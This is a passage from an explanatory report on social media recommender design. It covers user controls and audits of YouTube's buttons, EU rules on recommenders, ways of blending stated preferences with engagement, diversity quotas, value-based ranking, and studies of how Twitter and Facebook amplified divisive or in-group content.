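*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a survey of 300 American adults about YouTube's buttons for controlling recommendations. It found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. If both figures are right, about 46% of all respondents had used the button (0.56 × 0.83), which is a substantial share. Respondents may not remember accurately, and pressing a button once takes much less commitment than maintaining a set of sliders. But the survey suggests that low awareness explains much of the low use,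 so a platform could increase use by making its controls easier to find.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends offering users choices when they sign up or after a major update, and giving them controls for both single posts and whole topics. The Dutch focus groups had asked for much the same thing. One participant wanted the recommendations box to double as the "cockpit" for the settings.

### Whether a rejected topic comes back

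Even a popular control may have very little effect. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) of the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with more than 22,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each group, except the control group, where it sent none. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

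| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The inactive button was useful because people's feeds change anyway as they watch new things. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted some of that change as an effect of the controls.

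The audit by Liu and colleagues gave a very different result for "Not interested". They created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on newly recommended videos worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

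Both results could easily be correct. Mozilla's volunteers were ordinary viewers who occasionally rejected a video and otherwise watched whatever they liked. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and did nothing else that might have led YouTube to recommend the topic again. The button seems to work for extremely persistent users, which is not what people would expect from its label. Both audits describe YouTube as it was several years ago, and neither covers the conversational tools of 2026.

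Outsiders still know little about those newer tools. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the five platforms most popular with American teenagers and found nine common types of control. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, he concluded that little was understood about how platforms label content or how the tools change people's feeds. Labelling matters because a user who blocks "politics" may still see the bus report if the software has filed it under transport.

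Some controls deliberately let a topic return. TikTok tells users that its topic settings don't eliminate a subject entirely. In 2022, YouTube told The Verge that its controls did not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. This public-interest argument is serious, and it would apply to Nora if she tried to block all council news, but it doesn't justify a vague label. A company could tell people that "Not interested" means "somewhat less of this" and let them decide whether to press it.

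### Scope, duration and replacement

Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, uses an example in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) to suggest what a clear control would have to specify. Someone spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness because the person behaved like someone who wanted to know about it.

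Controls need a defined scope. Trattner distinguishes between the source, the subject and the style of coverage, since a person may want fewer disaster videos but still want to follow a local newspaper. Blocking recommendations about a subject should not unfollow accounts the user has chosen or hide the subject from search results. Software will sometimes misinterpret a request, so the platform should show how it has interpreted the user's words and let the user correct it.

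Users may want to see a topic less often, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice, and these are different requests. Trattner argues that a pause should last as long as the platform said it would, even if the user opens a related article in the meantime. A "show less" setting could keep adapting to behaviour, provided users know this.

For news, the right duration also depends on events. If Nora asks on Monday for more council news for seven days, the request will cover Thursday's vote and then expire, which suits her well. If she is tired of politics and asks for seven days without it, the control will also work as promised, but she will miss the vote and see council news again only after the decision has been made.

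People also need to know what will replace the content they remove. Trattner lists four possible replacements: content from followed sources, content on selected topics, popular content, or a mixture. The choice greatly affects exposure diversity. Suppose Nora's feed is 40% gossip, 30% football, 25% gardening and 5% local news, and she removes the gossip.

1. The original feed has an entropy of about 1.77 bits, where a higher number means a more even spread across more topics.
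2. If the software expands the remaining topics in proportion, her feed becomes 50% football, 42% gardening and 8% local news. The entropy falls to about 1.33 bits.
3. If it fills the gap with four new topics at 10% each, the entropy rises to about 2.57 bits.

Nora made the same request each time, but the platform's rule for filling the gap determined whether her feed became narrower or more varied. Few users would think to ask about that rule.

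Trattner also wants auditors to test corrections over time. They would check whether an excluded topic comes back early, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand the replacement feed. The baseline is needed because a topic can also decline for other reasons. Suppose disaster videos make up 20% of people's feeds during a flood and 12% a month after they press "show less". If similar users who didn't press it now see 16% because the flood is over, the control has cut the videos by a quarter (1 − 12/16), not 40%.

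Such tests would establish whether a platform keeps its promises to users, but Trattner notes that they would not show whether resetting a feed reduces polarisation or improves mental health.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives users some rights over recommenders. Article 27 requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to directly access the setting for switching between them.

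Article 38 applies only to services that the EU has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. Feeds that show the most popular or the newest posts first could qualify.

These duties cover information and choice, but neither article requires a varied feed. A list of the most popular posts might contain nothing about the council, and a platform can keep the profiled feed as its default. Trattner points out that neither article creates a general right to a full reset. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* adds that the Act does not fully prevent platforms from using algorithms that amplify misinformation or extreme content.

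The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that platforms let young people reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect minors. Trattner suggests extending the principle of lasting effects to adults.

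A further law, the Digital Fairness Act, may follow. The Commission was still preparing it in November 2026, including work on unfair personalisation, so it had not yet created any new rights. Trattner sees it as a chance to add protections, alongside better enforcement of existing law.

### Why defaults still decide most feeds

In the MovieLens experiment, three-quarters of users never used the control, although the site attracts people who care about recommendations. Those users received only the recommendations that the default setting produced.

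An optional setting adds little to the average variety of users' feeds if few people turn it on. Suppose 10% of the posts in an average feed come from unfamiliar sources. A platform adds a setting that raises this to 40%, and 5% of users turn it on. The average across all users rises to 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%. Raising the default from 10% to 12%, without adding a setting, would increase the average more. The setting would still be valuable to the people who used it, but they may well be those who were already curious about other sources.

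Defaults also influence people who change the settings, since most will start from the existing values and adjust them a little. MySky's designers gave constructiveness half the weight by default and decided which qualities count as constructive, acknowledging that "there is no value-free algorithm". Users can change the weight with a slider, but they can't easily replace the designers' definition of constructiveness.

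Some governments are therefore trying to change the default feed. In September 2026, Australia was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, so that people would get a chronological feed unless they chose otherwise (Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Meta and other companies object that users say they prefer chronological feeds but engage less when they get them. Lower engagement on its own is a poor measure of whether users are worse off, because people who stop scrolling on impulse also engage less.

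There are better reasons to doubt that a chronological default would serve public values. It gives the most space to whoever posts most often and makes it hard to find interesting people outside a user's network. Research reviewed by the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that it can also increase exposure to harmful content and lead people to switch back to the algorithmic feed. If Nora doesn't follow the local newspaper, a chronological feed will show her the bus report only when an account she follows shares it.

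A platform can also build variety into the default. In 2023, the video site Dailymotion introduced a home feed that reorders recommendations to include videos on subjects the user enjoys but that express strong or different opinions. Viewers don't have to find a setting or know which opinions they have been missing. Because they haven't asked for these videos, the company has to decide how many to show and how far to move them up the list.

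## Combining stated preferences, diversity and engagement in one ranking

To build variety into a default feed, a platform has to combine it with the ranking's other goals in a single list. In one workable design, the platform first trains a model to predict how users would judge each post if asked. It then scores each post by combining that prediction with predicted engagement, and finally applies a diversity rule to the whole list.

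### From a few answers to a prediction for every post

Survey answers are too scarce to train a large recommender, and if engineers add them to its training data, the behavioural records easily outweigh them. Meta instead put a small model on top of the one that already ranked Facebook's short videos. The large model had learned from an enormous number of views to predict many kinds of reaction. The small one takes those predictions as inputs, so it only has to learn how they relate to survey answers. For instance, it might learn that users tend to rate a video well when the large model predicts they will finish it, and badly when it predicts they will leave an angry comment.

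Before training the model, Meta reduced the five-point answers to two categories, which removed some noise. It also weighted the answers to correct for differences in who was asked and who replied. Meta uses the model's predictions in the final scoring formula and earlier, when the software gathers candidates. The earlier use may matter more for unusual content.

Bakhshi and colleagues used a similar method for their question about returning for more posts. They left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Engineers can read the weights in a model this simple. If nearly all the weight falls on predicted viewing time, the "stated" score mostly measures engagement, and blending it with an engagement score will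 change little.

### One formula, five posts

The simplest way to blend the two predictions is a weighted average:

Score = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × predicted stated value

The weight w runs from 0, which ranks by engagement alone, to 1, which ranks by stated value alone. The two sets of predictions need a similar spread, because if every engagement prediction lay between 0.40 and 0.45, engagement would hardly affect the order even with w at 0.5.

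Suppose Nora opposes the bus closures, and the software has five posts for three places in her feed. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Engagement | Stated value | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outrage from her own side | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| B: a friend's joke | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| C: analysis from her own side | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| D: analysis from the other side | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
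| E: the local paper's bus report | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.6 changes the feed from A, B, C to C, B, E. This removes the outrage and adds the bus report, but Nora still sees nothing from supporters of the closures.

Post A stays in the top three until w passes 0.5, when E overtakes it. A cautious team that tried only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would see the same three posts each time, though possibly in a different order, and might conclude that asking users makes no difference.

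No value of w would bring in D, because B, C and E each score higher on both measures. Nora's predicted rating of 0.55 suggests she would be fairly content to read the opposing analysis, but there is always something she would like more. A ranking can therefore follow her stated preferences faithfully and never show her the other side, even though she has not asked to avoid it.

Bakhshi and colleagues used a more cautious formula, which leaves most posts' scores unchanged. It adds a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and subtracts a penalty if it is below 0.38. The penalty grows as the prediction falls. They chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the posts above it would get a positive answer, and the lower one so that about 60% of the posts below it would get a negative answer.

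This protects users from unreliable predictions, but it may also change very little. If the formula started from the engagement scores in Nora's feed, C would get the bonus and A the penalty. The penalty is a fraction of A's shortfall of 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18, so A would still score more than 0.72. Nora would see A, B and C, as she did under engagement alone. On a real platform, the effect depends on how large these adjustments are compared with the usual gaps between posts' scores.

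### Three rules for adding variety

A diversity rule looks at the list instead of at single posts. The table applies three common rules to Nora's feed.

| Ranking | Feed | Total engagement | Total stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, no rule | A, B, C | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| w = 0.6, no rule | C, B, E | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| w = 0.6, other-side bonus of 0.10 | C, B, E | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| w = 0.6, other-side bonus of 0.15 | C, B, D | 1.50 | 1.95 |
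| w = 0.6, at least one other-side post | C, B, D | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| w = 0.6, repetition penalty | C, B, E | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| w = 0, repetition penalty | A, B, E | 2.00 | 1.50 |

A weighted diversity term gives a bonus to posts that add something the list lacks. Designers can set the bonus by hand, as here, or calculate it from how far a post would move the list towards a target mix, using a divergence metric like those in RADio. A bonus of 0.10 lifts D to 0.55, which isn't enough to pass E. A bonus of 0.15 moves D into third place, and 0.25 would move it to the top.

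The bonus in effect limits how much score the software will give up for diversity. The software shows an opposing post when it scores only slightly below the alternatives and drops it when the gap is larger, which is sensible if variety is one of several goals. But nobody can say in advance how often Nora will see opposing posts. If E scored 0.65 on Thursday morning, the day of the vote, the bonus of 0.15 would have no effect.

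A minimum quota provides that assurance. The software fills the list by score and, if the list has no post from the other side, replaces the lowest-scoring post with the other side's highest-scoring one. In the example, this lowers predicted engagement by 0.10 and predicted stated value by 0.15. The rule applies even when the other side has posted nothing worth reading, so it would be wise to add a minimum stated value and give the place to another post if none from the other side reaches it. Whether a platform may impose a quota on someone who hasn't asked for one is a separate question.

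A quota also works much better when w is high, because stated preferences can then determine which opposing post gets into the feed, even though they could not bring one in by themselves. Suppose a sixth post is a rant by a supporter of the closures, with an engagement score of 0.85 and a stated value of 0.10. With w at 0, the rant scores 0.85 and D scores 0.30, so the quota would show Nora the most infuriating opposing post available. With w at 0.6, the rant scores 0.40 and D scores 0.45, so the quota would show her D instead.

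A penalty for repetition lowers the score of any post that resembles one higher up. The table assumes that the software multiplies a post's score by 0.7 if a higher post argues for the same side. With w at 0.6, the penalty falls only on A, which was already excluded, so the feed does not change. With w at 0, it removes Nora's own-side analysis and keeps the outrage, because the outrage ranked higher. That feed has the lowest total stated value in the table. The rule needs only a measure of similarity, so it works for music and recipes as well as politics, and nobody has to decide what the "sides" are. But for the same reason, it can't ensure that any particular viewpoint appears.

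Some goals can't be expressed as a rule for a single list. Stray and colleagues describe a Dutch media group that changed its news recommender partly to raise the proportion of its articles recommended to at least one user. Every reader's list could satisfy a quota while most articles were recommended to no one. Spotify's definition of a fair playlist, by contrast, is easy to write as a quota because it requires songs by artists at different levels of popularity.

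### Ranking by nineteen values

A single score for stated value doesn't show why Nora likes a post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* replaces it with 19 scores, one for each value in Schwartz's list.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each post's text, images and links, together with definitions of all 19 values and two examples they had scored by hand. The model scored each value from 1, if the post reflected it slightly, to 6, if it reflected it strongly, and gave a 0 if the value was missing or the post contradicted it. A post attacking tolerance and a recipe therefore both score 0 for tolerance, so a user's request for more tolerance does not help rank the recipe above the attack.

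Users set a weight for each value between −1 and 1. The software multiplies each weight by the post's score for that value and adds up the results. Suppose Nora gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.5 and power −1. A post asking neighbours to help elderly passengers keep their old route might score 4 for caring and 2 for tradition, for a total of 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. A boast about humiliating a councillor might score 3 for power and nothing else, for a total of −3. Tied posts keep the order X gave them.

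Engagement has no weight of its own in this formula, but it still has a large influence because the researchers took the posts from people's For You feeds, where X had already selected them largely for predicted engagement.

The first experiment tested whether users could notice the difference the ranking made. In March 2025, 141 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected posts from their feeds, then filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, they saw two unlabelled lists of 20 posts side by side, both drawn from the same new sample of roughly 270 posts. One list was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked list 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

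Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring in 90% of rounds, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting other people. This may be because posts that upset nobody have no distinctive features.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. The researchers randomly limited them to between one and five sliders or let them adjust all 19. Participants later saw new posts and had to pick out the feed ranked by their own settings. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall. The rate was 72.6% for those who had changed one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed more, with no significant further decline as the number grew.

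The sliders changed the feeds a great deal. Among the 47 people who could use all 19, the order of the new feeds had almost no relationship with X's order (an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean an identical order). Their settings matched their questionnaire answers moderately well, with a correlation of 0.39. The two can differ because someone may care deeply about tradition and still not want to read much about it.

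These experiments show that people can express values through a ranking and often recognise the result. However, participants recognised their own settings in only 63.4% of attempts, which is modest for a control they had just used. They also didn't say which feed they would rather use, and each took part in a single session.

The method does nothing to ensure diversity, since users can turn opposing values down as far as they like. The researchers suggest limiting how far one person's settings can move a value from what is typical in the population. Such a limit would work like a quota for values and would stop users from turning any value off completely.

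### Inferring value from the anchor of a strong signal

Surveys and sliders require effort from users. Two research teams have instead tried to infer what users value from how they behave, without assuming that all engagement is good. Either method could supply the second number in the blended score.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as psychologists treat intelligence, as something that cannot be observed directly but affects many things that can. Their method needs one anchor, a strong signal whose meaning is fairly clear. On Twitter, they used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

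A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rarely used button can help to interpret other behaviour. Suppose people press it on 2% of the tweets they open but don't value, and on 0.5% of the tweets they open and reply to. If replying doesn't itself affect whether people press the button, they didn't value a quarter (0.5 ÷ 2) of the tweets they replied to, so a reply indicates a 75% chance that the user valued the tweet.

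Milli and colleagues applied the full version to three days of data on Twitter's recommended notifications. People usually open a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it, so presses of the button were concentrated among opened tweets. An early model ignored this and treated opening a tweet as evidence that the user did not value it. It estimated a 32% chance that a user valued a clicked tweet, below the 50% that the researchers had assumed before seeing any behaviour. Once they allowed clicking and opening to directly affect use of the button, the estimate rose to 65%.

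| What the user did | Estimated chance that the user valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0% |
| Clicked on the notification | 65% |
| Watched a video | 77% |
| Clicked on a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |

The model also captured combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. A long visit to the app was strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there from the phone's home screen (91%), but not if the user was already in the app (64%).

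The percentages depend on bold assumptions. To estimate the missing base rates, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. The order of the behaviours is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

Even the order may be unreliable. Replies rank very high here, whereas Epstein and colleagues found almost no relationship between people's values and the posts they replied to on X. This may be because notifications attract friendlier replies than a feed does. It may also be because of the anchor, since someone absorbed in a quarrel has little reason to press "See less often". If so, the method has measured only whether the recommendation annoyed people, which is narrower than value.

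Milli and colleagues checked only whether the relationships inside their model looked reasonable, and they recommend further checks. One is to ask people why they act as they do, since some users "favourite" a tweet only to bookmark it or to end a conversation. Another is to test whether the model's estimates predict survey answers.

### Inferring value from when people return

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) examines when users come back to a platform. It builds on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self and a reflective self share a session and the platform can't tell them apart. The paper proposes that moreish content brings people back quickly but its effect soon fades, while useful content has a weaker but longer-lasting effect.

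They describe this with a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

Rate of return = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

The sum covers all the user's past sessions, and t is the time since each one. The number μ is the rate at which the user would open the app anyway. Each session has an impulsive pull of strength α₁, which fades at speed β₁, and a useful pull of strength α₂, which fades at speed β₂. By assumption, β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster.

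Suppose both pulls have a strength of 0.4, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1 and time is in days. Right after the session, the impulsive pull is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the useful one is 0.4. A day later, the impulsive pull is about 0.03 and the useful one about 0.15. The software would attribute Nora's return to impulse if an evening of arguments brings her back within the hour but never the next day, and to usefulness if good local reporting brings her back on each of the following days.

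The software uses many such patterns to estimate two profiles for each user, one for moreish content and one for useful content, and ranks posts by the useful profile alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two profiles under certain conditions. The pulls must fade at different speeds, sessions must be varied enough to reveal what causes each pull, and a session's content must not depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds probably break this last condition, since they learn from each visit.

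The researchers ran the experiments on data generated from the model itself. In these simulations, ranking by the useful profile achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by a mix of the two profiles, as engagement does, achieved only about half that utility when the profiles conflicted even slightly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not distinguish the two pulls when both faded at the same speed.

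The amount of data needed is a bigger practical obstacle. One set of tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions, or about a million sessions for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need roughly 280 years to produce as many. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. This would help, but the profile would then describe a group. They also leave long-term addiction out of the model, so a person who returns every day out of habit would look like someone who finds the app useful.

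### How the ranking goes wrong

A blended ranking can fail while every part of it appears to be working, so designers need to know what to look for.

When survey answers are sparse, the model tends to predict values close to the average for every post. Suppose the predicted stated values in Nora's feed keep their order but only a fifth of their spread, so that A rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and C falls from 0.80 to 0.62. With w still at 0.6, the feed goes back to A, B, C. Designers can recognise this problem when changing w hardly changes the feed. If the answers are also skewed towards frequent users, the model may look accurate overall but do badly for everyone else. Designers will see this only if they check its accuracy separately for people who rarely visit. *Unbiased survey modelling* methods, such as *USM* (2024), are designed to correct the skew before it affects the ranking.

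Language models make mistakes when they label posts. In the Schwartz study, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points on a scale from 0 to 6. A single human rater differed from the other raters by 1.07, so the model did slightly better than a typical person. This is reassuring about random errors, which partly cancel out over a long feed, but not about consistent ones. The researchers warn that the model may favour values common in Western countries, and Stray and colleagues point to racial and gender biases in toxicity classifiers. Such errors lower the rank of one community's posts in many people's feeds at once. To find them, designers can have members of that community label a sample of posts.

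Labelling errors can also defeat the purpose of a quota. Suppose post A quotes a supporter of the closures to mock him, and the software labels it as an other-side post. A scores 0.48 and D scores 0.45, so A fills the quota and the feed becomes C, B, A. Nora would lose the bus report to a post that insults the people she was supposed to hear from. The platform's records would show that the quota had been met, so only someone who read the posts would notice the error.

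Creators will adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a blog post, says that YouTube's use of watch time encouraged needlessly long videos. Platforms have tried using measures that are harder to manipulate. Facebook and Yahoo looked at how long people stayed on a page after clicking, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. Facebook later trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled, which Stray and colleagues say work better than hand-made measures alone. If a ranking rewarded caring, some creators would probably start angry posts with a line about how much they care. The sign of gaming is that predicted value rises over time while new survey answers stay flat. Platforms therefore need to keep surveying people after the model is in use, including about recent posts that it rates highly.

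The last failure happens inside the company. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that platforms often let engagement dominate decisions about what to launch. If engagement falls after a redesign, somebody may well propose lowering w a little. In Nora's feed, lowering w from 0.6 to 0.45 replaces E with A. The feed becomes B, C, A, which has the same posts and total engagement as the feed before the redesign. A log of the weights would show only a small adjustment, so it should also record how the change affects a fixed sample of feeds.

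The balance can shift even if w stays the same. If engineers improve the engagement model and its predictions become more spread out, engagement gains influence over the order. A signal's meaning can also change. Milli and colleagues suggest this happened on Twitter when videos began to play automatically, so that watching one was no longer much of a choice.

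## Resolving conflicts between users' wishes and public-interest values

A platform can reserve a place in Nora's feed for a supporter of the bus closures, but she may object. Whether the platform should overrule her matters less if such conflicts are rare, so this section first looks at how far people's wishes differ from public values in practice.

### What Twitter's ranking added to people's own choices

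*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. In February 2023, each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

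Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether its author was expressing hostility towards the opposing side. Finally, they said whether it made them feel better or worse about their own political side (the in-group) and the other side (the out-group).

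A chronological feed already reflects people's decisions about whom to follow, so the comparison shows what the algorithm added. The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD is a large one.

Twitter's algorithm raised both partisanship and out-group hostility in the tweets it showed users by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, it raised expressed anger by 0.75 SD. After reading these tweets, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD), though the study did not test whether these feelings lasted.

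Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was succeeding by the company's measure while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less. So far, users' wishes don't conflict with the public interest, since both users and the public would have been better off with fewer of the political tweets the algorithm added.

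The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their judgements of hostility could also reflect their own politics, but the researchers got similar results when GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead.

### A feed built from stated preferences

The researchers then simulated a feed from participants' stated preferences. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

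One variant subtracted 0.5 from the score of any tweet expressing out-group hostility. A hostile tweet the user wanted would still score 0.5, which is higher than the score of a tweet the user was indifferent to. The penalty therefore changed only the order of tweets the user had rated equally.

| Difference from the chronological feed, in SD | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preferences | Stated preferences with hostility penalty |
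|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group hostility | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The feed based on stated preferences was much less hostile than Twitter's, but still slightly more hostile than a chronological feed. Following users' stated preferences mostly reduced hostility towards their own side, and it also meant they saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards their opponents hardly changed, appearing in 34% of political tweets in Twitter's feed and 33% in the new one.

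This is a real conflict between stated preferences and exposure diversity, but the study can't show how large it is. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. As in the example of Nora's five posts, the pool may have contained several rants from the other side and hardly any analysis like post D. Someone who rejected every opposing tweet might have objected to the rudeness rather than the disagreement. A platform has a far larger pool and could find out by asking people about civil posts from the other side.

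The hostility penalty is the most useful result for a designer. It cut the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents from 33% to 17% without moving the feed further from what users had asked for. It also avoided the increase in content from the reader's own side. If Nora says yes to 13 tweets, three of them hostile, and the feed has ten places, the software can leave out the hostile three and still fill every place with a tweet she wants.

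Such ties are partly a product of the three-point scale. If people had rated the tweets from 1 to 100, few would have tied, and any penalty would have made the feed worse by users' own ratings. But small differences on such a scale may not mean much to the rater. A designer could reasonably let public values decide between posts that a user rates almost equally, but would need to define how close the ratings must be.

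### Why the result for Facebook was different

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) found in *Automating Automaticity* that users' stated preferences pointed towards less in-group content. They interviewed 662 American Facebook users over video calls. Each participant went through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated those from people on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race but did not tell participants that the study was about race.

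When users wanted two posts equally, Facebook ranked the one from a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a gap of 1.11 places.

For a smaller group of Americans, they also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. People's own racial group supplied:

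- 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see
- 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook showed them
- 59.9% of the ten posts they had most recently engaged with.

Agan and colleagues argue that feeds end up more biased than their users want to be because people scroll quickly. When people react quickly, they favour familiar people, and the algorithm learns from those reactions. The researchers detected no racial bias in the ranking of Facebook's friend suggestions, which fits this explanation because people think harder about whom to befriend than about which post to like.

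Both studies can be right because one defines the in-group by race and the other by political party. Many people who favour their own race when choosing quickly would reject that preference if they noticed it. Far fewer are embarrassed to prefer their own party, and the Twitter researchers suggest that political in-group preferences may be partly deliberate. The posts also differ, since a friend of another race may be posting about her holiday, while a political opponent's tweet often argues against something the reader believes.

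Engagement may also work differently on the two platforms. On Twitter, people reply to opponents to argue with them, so engagement-based ranking can show users posts from the other side that they would not choose. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

Asking users what they want is therefore a good way to correct biases they would disown, but not preferences they endorse. If Nora's feed neglected posts from residents of a poorer district because she tends to scroll past unfamiliar names, asking her might well bring those posts back. But if it left out supporters of the closures because she disagrees with them, she could easily approve of the omission.

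### Who wants varied news

Surveys suggest that many people value variety, but that those who value it least are the ones the designers of a public-interest recommender would most want to reach.

*Interested in Diversity* (Bodó et al., 2019) surveyed a representative sample of 1,556 Dutch adults in late 2015. Respondents tended to agree that there is some news everybody should know about (an average of 5.5 out of 7). People who expected personalisation to bring them more topics were more favourable towards it, but the link was modest and seemed to hold mainly for those who felt confident about politics. Less confident people liked personalisation whether or not they expected it to bring them more topics.

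The researchers then grouped people by where they got their news. About 22% relied heavily on social media and made little use of newspapers or television. This was the youngest group, with the lowest income and the least political confidence. It also expected the least diversity from personalised news and cared least about a shared body of news. A newspaper that wants loyal subscribers has a commercial reason to offer variety to readers who value it, but companies have no such reason to offer it to this group.

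Those data are more than ten years old. A 2026 survey, described in the Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, asked people in dozens of countries which kind of news source they preferred. About 45% chose sources with no particular point of view, 22% chose sources that shared their own view and 15% chose sources that challenged it. The figures had changed little since 2020. In seven countries, the most common choice was news that shared the respondent's view.

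The 45% are evidence of demand for impartiality, which differs from demand for diversity. Someone could be happy with one neutral report on the bus plan and not want to read five opinions about it. Only the 15% clearly asked for what a deliberative recommender would give them.

People who prefer like-minded news are more partisan and more interested in politics than average, and more likely to comment on news and pay for it. The Dutch social media users, by contrast, neither objected to variety nor looked for it. Indifferent readers like these may accept a varied feed that committed partisans would turn off.

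Some people may also want like-minded news because conventional journalism has served them badly. Benton (2025), in *How do you like your news?*, reports on research suggesting that women and younger, poorer and less educated people may feel less attached to journalistic norms for this reason. If so, a designer who treats their preference as a defect will probably make their distrust worse.

People are also wary of having software choose their news at all. In a survey of 27 countries for the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), about half of respondents were comfortable with automated news selection, fewer than for music or television. Some feared missing important stories. Others objected to any selection, including an Argentine man who said, "I don't like news to be imposed on or chosen for me." *Opportunity structures for user acceptance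 of news recommender systems (NRS)* (Strikovic, Blassnig and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 5,073 people in five countries, found that concerns about news recommenders were stronger than perceived benefits.

People who dislike algorithmic selection may disagree about a diversity rule, depending on why they dislike it. Those who think it hides important stories might welcome the rule, while those who dislike having news chosen for them would see the rule as more of the same.

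### A reader who knows what she is refusing

Most people who see little opposing content have never decided to avoid it, but the conflict is harder to resolve when someone has. Suppose Nora reads the main arguments for the bus closures, still disagrees and tells the platform to show her nothing more from that side. The platform shows her a sample of what she would miss, and she confirms her choice. Tie-breaking cannot help here, because she has refused all such posts.

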